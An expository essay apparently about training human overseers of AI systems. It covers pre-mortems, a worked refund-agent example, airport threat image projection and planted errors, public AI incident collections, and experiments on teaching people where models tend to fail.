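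Pre-mortems are also less certain to produce more reasons when the comparison exercise is demanding. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and those who did a pre-mortem produced no more reasons than those who imagined the worst case. In a follow-up with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem group did produce more.

### Lower confidence

Klein, Veinott and Wiggins tested how a pre-mortem affects confidence in a plan in 2010. Collins reports that 178 university students judged a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions, which included a pre-mortem, listing the plan's pros and cons, and listing only its cons. The pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

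Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the students' ratings can't show whether their confidence in the plan was justified. An overseer who trusted an AI agent less after a pre-mortem might simply reject more of its work, like the overseer after the imaginary course A.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with a much simpler plan. Their 53 students read an email from a university's IT department, which gave them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed completely lost more confidence in it than students who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in a group made no reliable difference, although the researchers had expected groups to lose more confidence. Keysor and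 colleagues conclude that the procedure "led to better idea generation", but they report ratings of confidence and understanding, not counts or assessments of ideas.

A much larger set of experiments gave less favorable results. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) had 2,345 people predict basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solve anagrams. The pre-mortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were also no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or revising a prediction.

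These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a basketball fan has no control over a playoff. A project team can change its plan, and the last step of Klein's procedure requires somebody to try. Still, the finding about blame plausibly applies to overseers, who may be more comfortable blaming a failure on the vendor's model than admitting that they approved 40 refunds without opening them. A leader could ask everyone to include at least one cause within their own job.

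### Failures correctly foreseen

For oversight, the most important result is whether people name the failures that later occur. Few of these experiments could measure this, because most used plans with no known outcome.

*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared lawyers' estimates of their chances of reaching a goal in a case with how the case ended. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those who first had to give reasons why they might fall short were no more accurate. They considered what *might* go wrong, which Klein thinks is a weaker exercise than imagining that the failure has already happened, so the result doesn't count directly against pre-mortems. But it shows that people can write down reasons for failure without forecasting any better.

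The best evidence for pre-mortems comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which used a historical case to compare them with ordinary brainstorming. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers took part, in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems nobody had foreseen. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and noted which ones matched the real problems.

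The pre-mortem teams identified more of the real problems and more risks that the judges rated highly. This comes much closer to showing foresight than a count of reasons does. But 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size, so each method had only about a dozen teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo. Gallop reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

A pre-mortem can also improve results even if nobody names the right failure. In one set of timed field exercises, 52 Army cadets worked in teams that used either a pre-mortem or the standard military method of evaluating a plan. Teams committed fewer fouls with the pre-mortem and took no longer. They may have foreseen the fouls they avoided, or the pre-mortem may have made them more careful in general.

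The largest record of real use comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by EFCOG, an association of contractors that run such sites, analyses 39 pre-mortems that identified 1,232 risks. A typical session took about three hours. Project teams later reviewed each activity in turn for risks they had missed. Of the 425 risks that entered the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and the rest from the later reviews.

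The pre-mortem went first, and that alone could explain its larger share of the risks. Suppose that each method, used alone, would find 65 of every 100 risks, and that finding a risk with one method doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. The pre-mortem is credited with 65 risks, and the review can add only 0.65 × 35, or about 23, because the team has already listed the rest of what it would find. The pre-mortem's share is then 65 ÷ 88, or 74%, so two equally good methods would produce the split that EFCOG found. The analysis also compares the two lists of predictions only with each other, not with what eventually went wrong.

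Checking a pre-mortem's predictions against later failures requires a written record, which some organisations choose not to keep. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) held pre-mortems on government strategy "without a written record", partly because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. A company worried about lawsuits might be tempted to do the same with its AI systems.

### A pre-mortem for a refund agent

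In an invented example, an online shop plans to let an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent can pay refunds of up to £100 by itself and must pass larger or doubtful claims to staff. It will make about 400 decisions a day, and an overseer will review 30 of them. The leader of the pre-mortem asks the team to imagine that six months have passed, the shop has switched the agent off, and the finance director wants to know what happened.

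The team's list will help the overseer only once each cause is paired with a sign the overseer can observe. *AI-FMEA*, which adapts the engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, is similar to a pre-mortem but more systematic. It links each failure to its causes, to signals that would reveal it and to controls that would limit the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists possible failures such as tools that time out, changes to the software that an agent relies on, and unclear rules about who takes over a difficult case. The refund team can add signals and controls to its own list in the same way.

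| Imagined cause | Cue for the overseer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system timed out, the agent tried again, and customers received two refunds. | Two refunds for the same order | Make a test payment system time out 20 times and count the payments. |
| Customers discovered that the words "arrived broken" always worked. | A rising share of claims for broken goods | Submit 50 invented claims, half of which contradict the delivery record. |
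| The shop shortened its returns period, but the agent kept applying the old one. | Refunds on orders older than the new limit | Change the policy in a test copy and submit requests from either side of the limit. |
| Doubtful cases went to a mailbox that nobody read. | The age of the oldest unanswered case | Send a dummy case and time the reply. |
| After weeks without a problem, the overseer began approving refunds unread. | Approvals that take only a few seconds | Plant ten wrong refunds in the review queue and count how many the overseer catches. |

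Teams often produce overlapping causes. Someone might add that customers split a £180 claim into two claims of £90 to stay under the limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) contains a useful rule for sorting recorded incidents, which works for imagined ones too. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same specific measure would detect or prevent both. An alert for a second refund on one order would catch both the split claims and the repeated payments, so the overseer needs to learn only one cue. (It should be an alert and not a block, because a customer may have returned two items in different weeks.)

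The measure has to be concrete, so advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count. Under the same rules, it is better to name the underlying defect than the failure to notice it. If someone in the refund team writes "we didn't test it enough", the leader should ask what the missing test would have found.

### Causes that nobody in the room could imagine

All five causes in the table come from things the team already knows about, such as payments, customers and busy colleagues. Most could have happened with a human clerk. The team knows far less about how this model misreads a message.

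Suppose that when a customer mentions two orders in one message, the agent often mistakenly refunds the more expensive one. Somebody might write "it refunds the wrong order" in the pre-mortem, but nobody could say when that happens without seeing the model's output. To find out, the team could run the agent on 1,000 past requests for which staff have already established the right decision. Say that 20 of these mention two orders and the agent gets 6 of them wrong, along with 10 of the other 980. The overall error rate is only 1.6%, which might not worry anyone, but somebody who reads the 16 errors could notice that six of them involve two orders.

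An overseer who knew the pattern could find more errors by reading fewer decisions. Thirty decisions picked at random would contain about half an error on average (30 × 0.016 = 0.48). About eight of the 400 daily decisions would involve two orders, and reading those eight would turn up between two and three errors. The overseer could also use records of how similar agents have failed elsewhere to decide where to look, though another company's agent may have different weaknesses.

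If the shop dated its list, it could later check how many failures it had foreseen. Suppose the pre-mortem produced 20 causes, and eight kinds of failure occurred in the first six months, five of them on the list. The team foresaw five of the eight and missed three. The 15 causes that never happened are harder to interpret. Some were probably far-fetched, but the team may have prevented others by fixing them before launch. The design of Gallop's torpedo study avoids this difficulty. Researchers could describe an AI agent whose failures its owner has already recorded, ask one set of teams for a pre-mortem and another for an ordinary list of risks, and count how many of the recorded failures each set names.

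## Libraries of recorded failures: airport screening and AI incidents

The shop in the refund example could read about other companies' failures before launching its agent. Airports use their records more actively, inserting X-ray images of weapons from a library into the bag scans that security officers are checking. This gives the officers practice with threats they would otherwise rarely see, and the airport learns how many they miss. An overseer of a fairly reliable AI system has much the same job, but nearly all the evidence on planted threats comes from airports and psychology laboratories.

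### Threat image projection

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it had added one. If it had, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. If it hadn't, officers inspect the bag further. The software records each hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for officers whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

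The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 work by Broadbent about people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

To test whether the scores predict how well officers detect real prohibited items, Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 officers at one European airport had seen over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the same officers. The officers caught 79% of these items. Officers whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

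So the scores help to distinguish better officers from worse ones, but they overstate how well officers detect real items. Hit rates were higher for projected images, probably because some of them are easy to spot. In an earlier study, officers thought that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Hit rates at the airport also rose over the four years, but the data don't show whether the officers became more skilled or came to recognise the pictures. They may have recognised them because each library held only about 1,000 images and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

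A score also needs enough images behind it. Its reliability is the share of the variation between officers that reflects real differences in skill and not the luck of who got easy images. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before an employer acts on an individual's score. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data well, predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

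new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the number of images from 100 to 200 would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

One thing the scores leave out is false alarms, so they can't be turned into a measure of sensitivity.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Airports plant threats partly because people tend to overlook things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with a search task loosely based on baggage screening. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that people in that task missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see when they were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner.

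Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often see the target after they have pressed the button for "nothing there". They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
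| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. An easy way to use this finding would be a review queue that lets an overseer take back the last approval. But the participants took less than three seconds per display on average. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that later experiments with harder searches found that a chance to correct the answer didn't remove the effect. An undo button would probably help someone who approves refunds every few seconds more than someone who reads contracts.

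The experimenters had told everyone that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. The group without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools. As in the prescribing experiment, no group went unwarned, so the warning's effect is unknown, but it didn't solve the problem.

How well people spot a target seems to depend on how often they see that kind of target, not just on how often they find any target at all. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who catches a model's common mistakes every day may therefore be poor at catching an unusual one.

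The effect of rarity is less clear in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, and that a 2003 study found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that later research did find the effect in trained radiologists. Many people who review AI output work at roughly a radiologist's pace, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity affects them.

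### Refresher training with frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right.

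In the design Chen and Howe describe, participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, of which 2% contained a target, without feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, of which half contained a target, and gave feedback on those. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, d′, stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Two later studies, one of professionals who screen for cervical cancer and one of airport officers, found that bursts raised sensitivity as well.

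The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. If the same is true of AI output, an overseer who starts each day with a short exercise and then reads 100 outputs would lose the benefit well before the last one.

The alternative is to spread planted targets through the whole day, as airports do. Chen and Howe tested this in simulated breast screening. Volunteers looked for letters in one experiment and for blurry discs resembling tumours in another. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and planted targets raised the overall rate to 44%. In both experiments, hits and false alarms tended to rise together, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

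However, Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a demanding alternative, the Australian practice of having two people read every image. They kept the workload equal by giving each reader who saw planted targets half as many ordinary images. Their results suggest that planted targets are no better than a second reader for the same effort, but don't show whether planted targets help someone who works alone, as many overseers of AI do. Each experiment also had only 13 or 14 people doing the initial reading, so it could have missed a modest difference.

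### Planted errors help with their own kind

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays with a planted T and gave feedback on them, and the false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%. This suggests that students became better at telling whether a T was present, not just more willing to report one, although false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′, a measure of that ability.

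The next experiment is the most important for building a library of AI errors. Students now looked for either a T or an O. When the researchers planted only one of these letters, students became better at finding it but no better at finding the other. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the more students improved at finding it. Eye tracking showed that another 32 students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result.

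Other studies had similar results. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%, whereas frequent tools of one type helped them find a rare tool of another. According to innovations report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, 16 young adults got better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage, but the improvement didn't carry over when the researchers changed the knives' sizes. The Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms were likewise no better prepared for wrong diagnoses.

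Letters on a screen are far simpler than AI output, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of one category would help with the whole category. Until someone settles this, an employer should assume that planted errors make overseers better at noticing only similar errors. An overseer who keeps meeting planted arithmetic mistakes might check sums more carefully but overlook an invented source. The physicians in Pakistan faced errors that researchers had made up, but a training library would ideally contain mistakes the model itself has made.

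In a fourth experiment, with 81 students, planted targets helped even when nothing distinguished them from ordinary ones. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help mostly because students encounter targets more often, and less because of feedback. They still recommend feedback, because a student who misses a planted target and isn't told doesn't know there was one.

### What planted errors could do for an AI overseer

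Suppose an overseer reads 100 outputs a day and 1 in 200 is wrong. The overseer will see an error about every other day, which adds up to 100 errors in 20,000 outputs over 200 working days.

Now the employer adds 10 planted errors a day. The overseer reads 110 outputs, of which 10.5 on average are wrong, so the error rate rises from 0.5% to about 9.5%. Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates without corrections, 31% at 2% prevalence and 19% at 10%, give a rough idea of the effect. At those rates, the overseer would catch 81 of the 100 real errors instead of 69. The overseer would probably catch fewer than 69 before the change, because errors at 0.5% prevalence are likely to be harder to catch than errors at 2%.

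An overseer who catches more failures may also reject more correct outputs, depending on why they catch more. There are three cases to compare, all starting with an overseer who rejects 1% of correct outputs.

| | Real errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 19,900) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 69 | 199 | 2.82 |
| Planted errors, only the threshold moves | 81 | about 520 | 2.82 |
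| Planted errors, only the hit rate rises | 81 | 199 | 3.20 |

In the middle row, which resembles Wolfe's result with bursts, the overseer rejects about 320 more correct outputs to catch 12 more errors. That would be worthwhile for drug doses but not for product descriptions. The last row resembles what Becker and colleagues found. In both cases the overseer also has 2,000 extra outputs to read. Planting three errors a day would be close to the rate at airports and would add less work, but it would raise the error rate in the queue only to about 3.4%, so the gain would presumably be smaller.

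Planted errors also let the employer measure the overseer's skill. Without them, 100 errors would take 200 days to pass through the queue, and nobody would know about the ones the overseer missed. With 10 planted a day, the employer has 100 known errors after two working weeks, and that number was enough for a first indication of an airport officer's skill. The employer can also use planted errors to find out when people tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of projected images in which officers' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

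Two precautions in the airport procedure are worth copying. An overseer who finds a planted error should still check the original output, just as the officer looks at the bag again. The software also has to withdraw any planted error that the overseer approves, or a customer will receive a wrong refund. Buser and colleagues add that officers who see threats only as projected images may start to assume that a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was projected. This is one reason they recommend keeping covert tests.

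### Learning from other people's failures

Stories about failures are easier to use than planted errors because they don't require changes to the software. In *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance* (2006), Joung, Hesketh and Neal had some firefighters read case studies of past incidents in which people made errors with severe consequences, while others read versions of the same incidents handled without errors. The experiment produced some evidence that the stories with errors prepared firefighters better for new incidents.

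Both groups read stories, so the comparison can help show what a story should contain but can't show whether stories work better than other training. The firefighters also knew their job already and read about mistakes they might make themselves. An AI overseer needs to learn a machine's mistakes, which may be unlike any a colleague would make. As Hoffman and colleagues warned, a string of failures may only create distrust in someone who doesn't yet know what normal behaviour looks like.

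A story about an error can explain why it happened and which sign revealed it, but it gives readers no practice in finding that sign among 100 ordinary outputs, which is what people in the rarity experiments failed to do.

### Public collections of AI failures

The best-known source of such stories is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles. Editors review them and group reports of the same event into one incident.

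In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined 1,339 incidents from the database, covering 2015 to 2025, to find how many involved people relying on an AI system without adequate checking. Three language models rated each incident, which counted as overreliance only if all three agreed. One of the researchers then checked the ratings. The number of overreliance incidents grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade.

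Requiring all three models to agree excludes doubtful cases but probably also some real ones. Two of the models came from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes. No labelling method can recover what the original article left out, such as whether anyone looked at the output before it was used.

*RealHarm* (2025), by Le Jeune and colleagues, is narrower. It collects problematic conversations between people and AI applications, taken from a review of publicly reported incidents, and labels each with its harm and cause from the deploying company's point of view. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and damage to the company's reputation was the most common harm. The second finding may partly reflect the source, since incidents that reach the news are usually embarrassing for the company involved.

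*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. Experts developed it by reading 150 traces, the full logs of agents attempting a task, rather than news reports. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. Examples include repeating a finished step and stopping before the task is complete. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces.

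They measured how well the experts agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their kappa was 0.88, which means they agreed 94% of the time if they would have agreed half of the time by chance. So the categories are clear enough for trained readers to apply consistently, which is useful in a course.

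### How well would these collections teach?

Ibrahim and colleagues mention one incident that would make a good lesson. Lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. A trainer can turn this into a condition (the model supplies legal precedents), a sign (a citation that no legal database contains) and a check (look up every case before filing). The lesson doesn't depend much on which model wrote the brief.

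Most news reports describe the harm at length, but few include the model's version, the exact prompt or the output as the overseer saw it. A clinician who reads that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice learns very little about which advice to double-check.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often a failure occurs. Suppose invented citations occur 50 times a year and half of them reach the news, while subtly wrong summaries occur 1,000 times and 1% of them do. A database would hold 25 incidents of the first kind and 10 of the second, although the second is 20 times as common. Such a gap could arise because opposing lawyers look up citations, while few people compare a summary with the original. A course built on these counts would direct attention to errors that somebody else was likely to catch anyway. Becker's experiments suggest that this might reduce attention to other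 errors, although the students in them did not get worse at finding the letter that was never planted.

MAST is better in this respect because its traces come from complete runs, so researchers can count how often each failure occurred. The traces also look like the logs that an overseer of agents reads. But the rates apply to particular systems running on models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of those models. The categories may stay useful for longer than the rates. For example, it is still worth checking whether a new agent stopped before the task was complete, even if nobody knows how often that happens.

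None of these three papers tested whether people oversee AI better after studying the collected cases. Ibrahim and colleagues counted incidents, Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether safety filters would have prevented them, and Cemri and colleagues wanted to help developers build better systems. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving one group cases from a public collection, another group the same number of recent errors by the model they will oversee, and a third group neither, then comparing the groups' d′ on new outputs from that model.

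The Berlin and letter-search results suggest that recent errors by the same model would be the best training material. An organisation can collect these by having overseers save each error they find, with the input, the output, the right answer, the model's version and a note on what made the error noticeable. The same file can supply both stories and planted errors. Like the interviews in cognitive task analysis, it will contain only errors that somebody noticed, so the organisation should also have someone recheck a random sample of approved outputs. If that person reads 1,000 approvals and finds 4 errors, about 4 in every 1,000 approved outputs are wrong, a rate that could not be worked out from a collection of news stories. This is slow when errors are rare, and researchers have developed faster ways of finding where a model fails, some of them automatic.

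## Teaching people a model's measured weak spots

Rechecking approved outputs finds a model's errors one at a time. An organisation that has a few thousand inputs with known answers can run the model on all of them and look for groups of inputs it gets wrong unusually often. A failure pattern is a plain-language description of one of these groups, such as "questions that involve dividing fractions". Computer scientists have tested whether people who learn a model's failure patterns use the model better.

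### Learning from chosen examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that people decide whether to trust an AI by recalling similar cases. In its model, a person who sees a new question looks for remembered examples that resemble it and follows their lesson, giving more weight to the closer ones. If no examples are similar enough, the person falls back on old habits. Each example has a radius, which determines how similar a question must be for the lesson to apply. A lesson about one soccer player might extend to all of soccer or only to that player's club.

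Under this assumption, software can calculate which examples to teach. It picks the example that would most reduce the number of wrong final answers, then the one that would help most after that, and so on. The researchers proved that, if every lesson holds throughout its region, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. A simulated person who learned exactly as assumed improved from 91% to 96% accuracy on an image-labelling task after four examples.

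Real people did less well. The researchers hired 150 crowdworkers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They could use a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of them first studied nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, compared two similar questions that called for opposite decisions, and wrote a rule about when to use the AI.

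In the test, these workers scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the right ones, and an untaught group scored 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A more basic problem was that only 25 of the 50 taught workers had worked out the right lessons, judging by the rules they wrote. Some of the others wrote rules that were far too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when the real pattern covered only a narrow group such as musicians.

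The 25 who got the lessons right scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. This doesn't prove the lessons helped, because careful workers would probably write better rules and answer more questions correctly. The AI's error boundary was about as simple as Marvin's, since the topic alone determined whether it was right. Even so, half the workers couldn't infer it from nine examples with feedback.

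### Stating the pattern outright

A trainer can tell people where a model tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements of how well an AI does on a particular kind of input. They hired 225 crowdworkers to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. In each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third had a simulated AI, and a third had the same AI along with the statements.

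Each worker judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. The weak groups included reviews of fewer than 50 words and a pair of similar woodpecker species. A description beside each item from a weak group gave the AI's accuracy on similar items, so workers didn't have to remember anything.

For reviews and birds, workers who had the AI with descriptions were more accurate than workers with no AI, but not reliably more accurate than workers who had the AI alone. For satellite images, people were correct about 90% of the time by themselves, and the AI made no reliable difference, with or without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

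The descriptions clearly helped with the woodpeckers. Workers could tell the two species apart without the AI, but many followed its mistakes unless a description warned them. The warnings on fake reviews didn't raise accuracy in either weak group. Workers without an AI were right about only 56% of the reviews, so they had little knowledge of their own to fall back on. Workers with the AI could still have been right about 80% of the reviews in the weaker group by reversing its verdict on each one, since every review was either truthful or fake.

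Workers with descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more for items that had no description, which Cabrera and colleagues had not expected. Relying on it more was sensible in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of those items. At work, however, a missing warning may only mean that nobody has tested the model on that kind of input.

### Turning errors into lessons

The AI in both of these experiments was simulated, so the researchers knew its weak spots in advance. With a real model, someone has to find them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated most of this work in a system called IntegrAI. It has six steps:

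1. Researchers record how well people do the task alone, and when they rely on the AI if they have it.
2. Software converts every input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together. It then searches for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model reads 15 examples from inside a region and 5 from outside it, and writes a sentence that tells them apart.
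4. The software finds two counterexamples, which are the outside example that fits the sentence best and the inside example that fits it worst. The language model rewrites the sentence with these in view, and the step repeats.
5. A trainee tries an example from the region and learns whether they and the AI were right. The trainee then reads the description, advice to use or ignore the AI, and the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and can browse more examples. After the last region, the trainee repeats any lessons they got wrong.
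6. The trainee takes a test without feedback.

The second step is more than a search for the model's errors. The software scores each possible rule by its gain:

gain = wrong answers under people's present habits − wrong answers if they followed the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 photographs taken at night, and people accept the AI's answer on all of them. The AI is wrong on 40, and people would be wrong on 25 if they judged the photographs themselves. The rule "ignore the AI here" then has a gain of 15, because it prevents 15 errors. If people would be wrong on 50, the same rule would have a gain of −10, even though the AI makes the same number of errors. The region also can't be too small or too large, and the same advice has to be right for most of the inputs in it.

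In one example, the region consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the empty road, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. A counterexample, a photograph of a busy city street at night, exposed the omission. After two rounds, the description included the lack of traffic.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

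Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, crowdworkers decided whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Some people saw advice beside each question or photograph on whether to use the AI, either after the lessons or instead of them.

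| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after practice without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

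The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for the number of comparisons), but it is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. People who practised with feedback but saw no descriptions reached 80.4%, which is 2.2 points lower than the group that had the lessons, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The descriptions were also vague. One covered city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather, which fits most photographs taken from a car. Practice and feedback may have helped mainly by showing people that the AI was worth using. People who had the lessons used its answer for 25.5% of the photographs, compared with 16.5% for people who had none.

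The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the people and gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, often with a note of uncertainty. The group that received no lessons had also seen a card listing the model's accuracy by subject, from 42% on global facts to 86% on psychology and sociology, so they already had much of the information in the lessons.

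People also had very little to gain from knowing the model's weak spots. According to the card, people averaged about 50%, and the model scored lower than that in only three of the listed subjects: global facts (42%), machine learning (43%) and moral scenarios (44%). If people would have scored 50% in each of these, ignoring the model there would have raised their scores by 8, 7 and 6 points, an average of 1.5 points across the 14 subjects in the experiment. With groups of this size, only a difference of about 5 points could have been distinguished from chance, so the experiment could have missed the effect even if people had learned the weak spots perfectly.

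Among the people who had the AI's help on the exam questions, those who got advice without lessons did worst, scoring 5.2 points below the untaught group and taking about six seconds longer per question. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Mozannar suggests that recommendations alone confuse people, who also dislike being told what to do. But the evidence that such advice hurts is weak, with p at about 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. People who got the same kind of advice about traffic lights scored 4.2 points above the untaught group, though that could also be chance.

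### Which patterns are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) examined three possible reasons why the lessons on exam questions had failed: GPT-3.5's errors might not form patterns, the software might describe the patterns badly, or team accuracy might be the wrong measure of what people had learned.

They judge whether a group of inputs is worth a lesson by two numbers:

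coverage = wrong outputs in the group ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group ÷ right outputs in the group

Suppose a model summarises 1,000 contracts and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the 1,000 contracts have handwritten changes, and the model gets 30 of those wrong. Another 300 are longer than 20 pages, and the model gets 40 of those wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
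|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten changes (60) | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Longer than 20 pages (300) | 40 | 260 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| All contracts (1,000) | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The long contracts have higher coverage, but teaching overseers to recheck them is much less useful. An overseer who rechecks the summaries of contracts with handwritten changes will find an error in half of them. For long contracts, the overseer will find an error in one of every seven or eight summaries, which is hardly better than the one in ten they would find by choosing at random.

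Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the group wrong. They note that a lower threshold may make sense in medicine, or for a model that rarely fails.

They then looked for such groups in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each requires. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The three Claude 3 models each had four to seven. The researchers left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, although it would have been very useful to teach if the failures were genuine.

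So the errors did follow patterns, including on the exam questions. GPT-3.5's error ratio exceeded 0.5 in all five maths subjects in MMLU, but a lesson covering every maths subject would amount to telling people not to use the model for maths.

The result for GPT-4o is less encouraging. Its users would have only one pattern to learn, but about 89% of the model's errors would fall outside that pattern. A trainer could cover more of them by lowering the threshold, but warnings would then be wrong more often. As of late 2026, the best models make far fewer errors on school maths than GPT-4o did, so a trainer would probably have to look for patterns in harder work.

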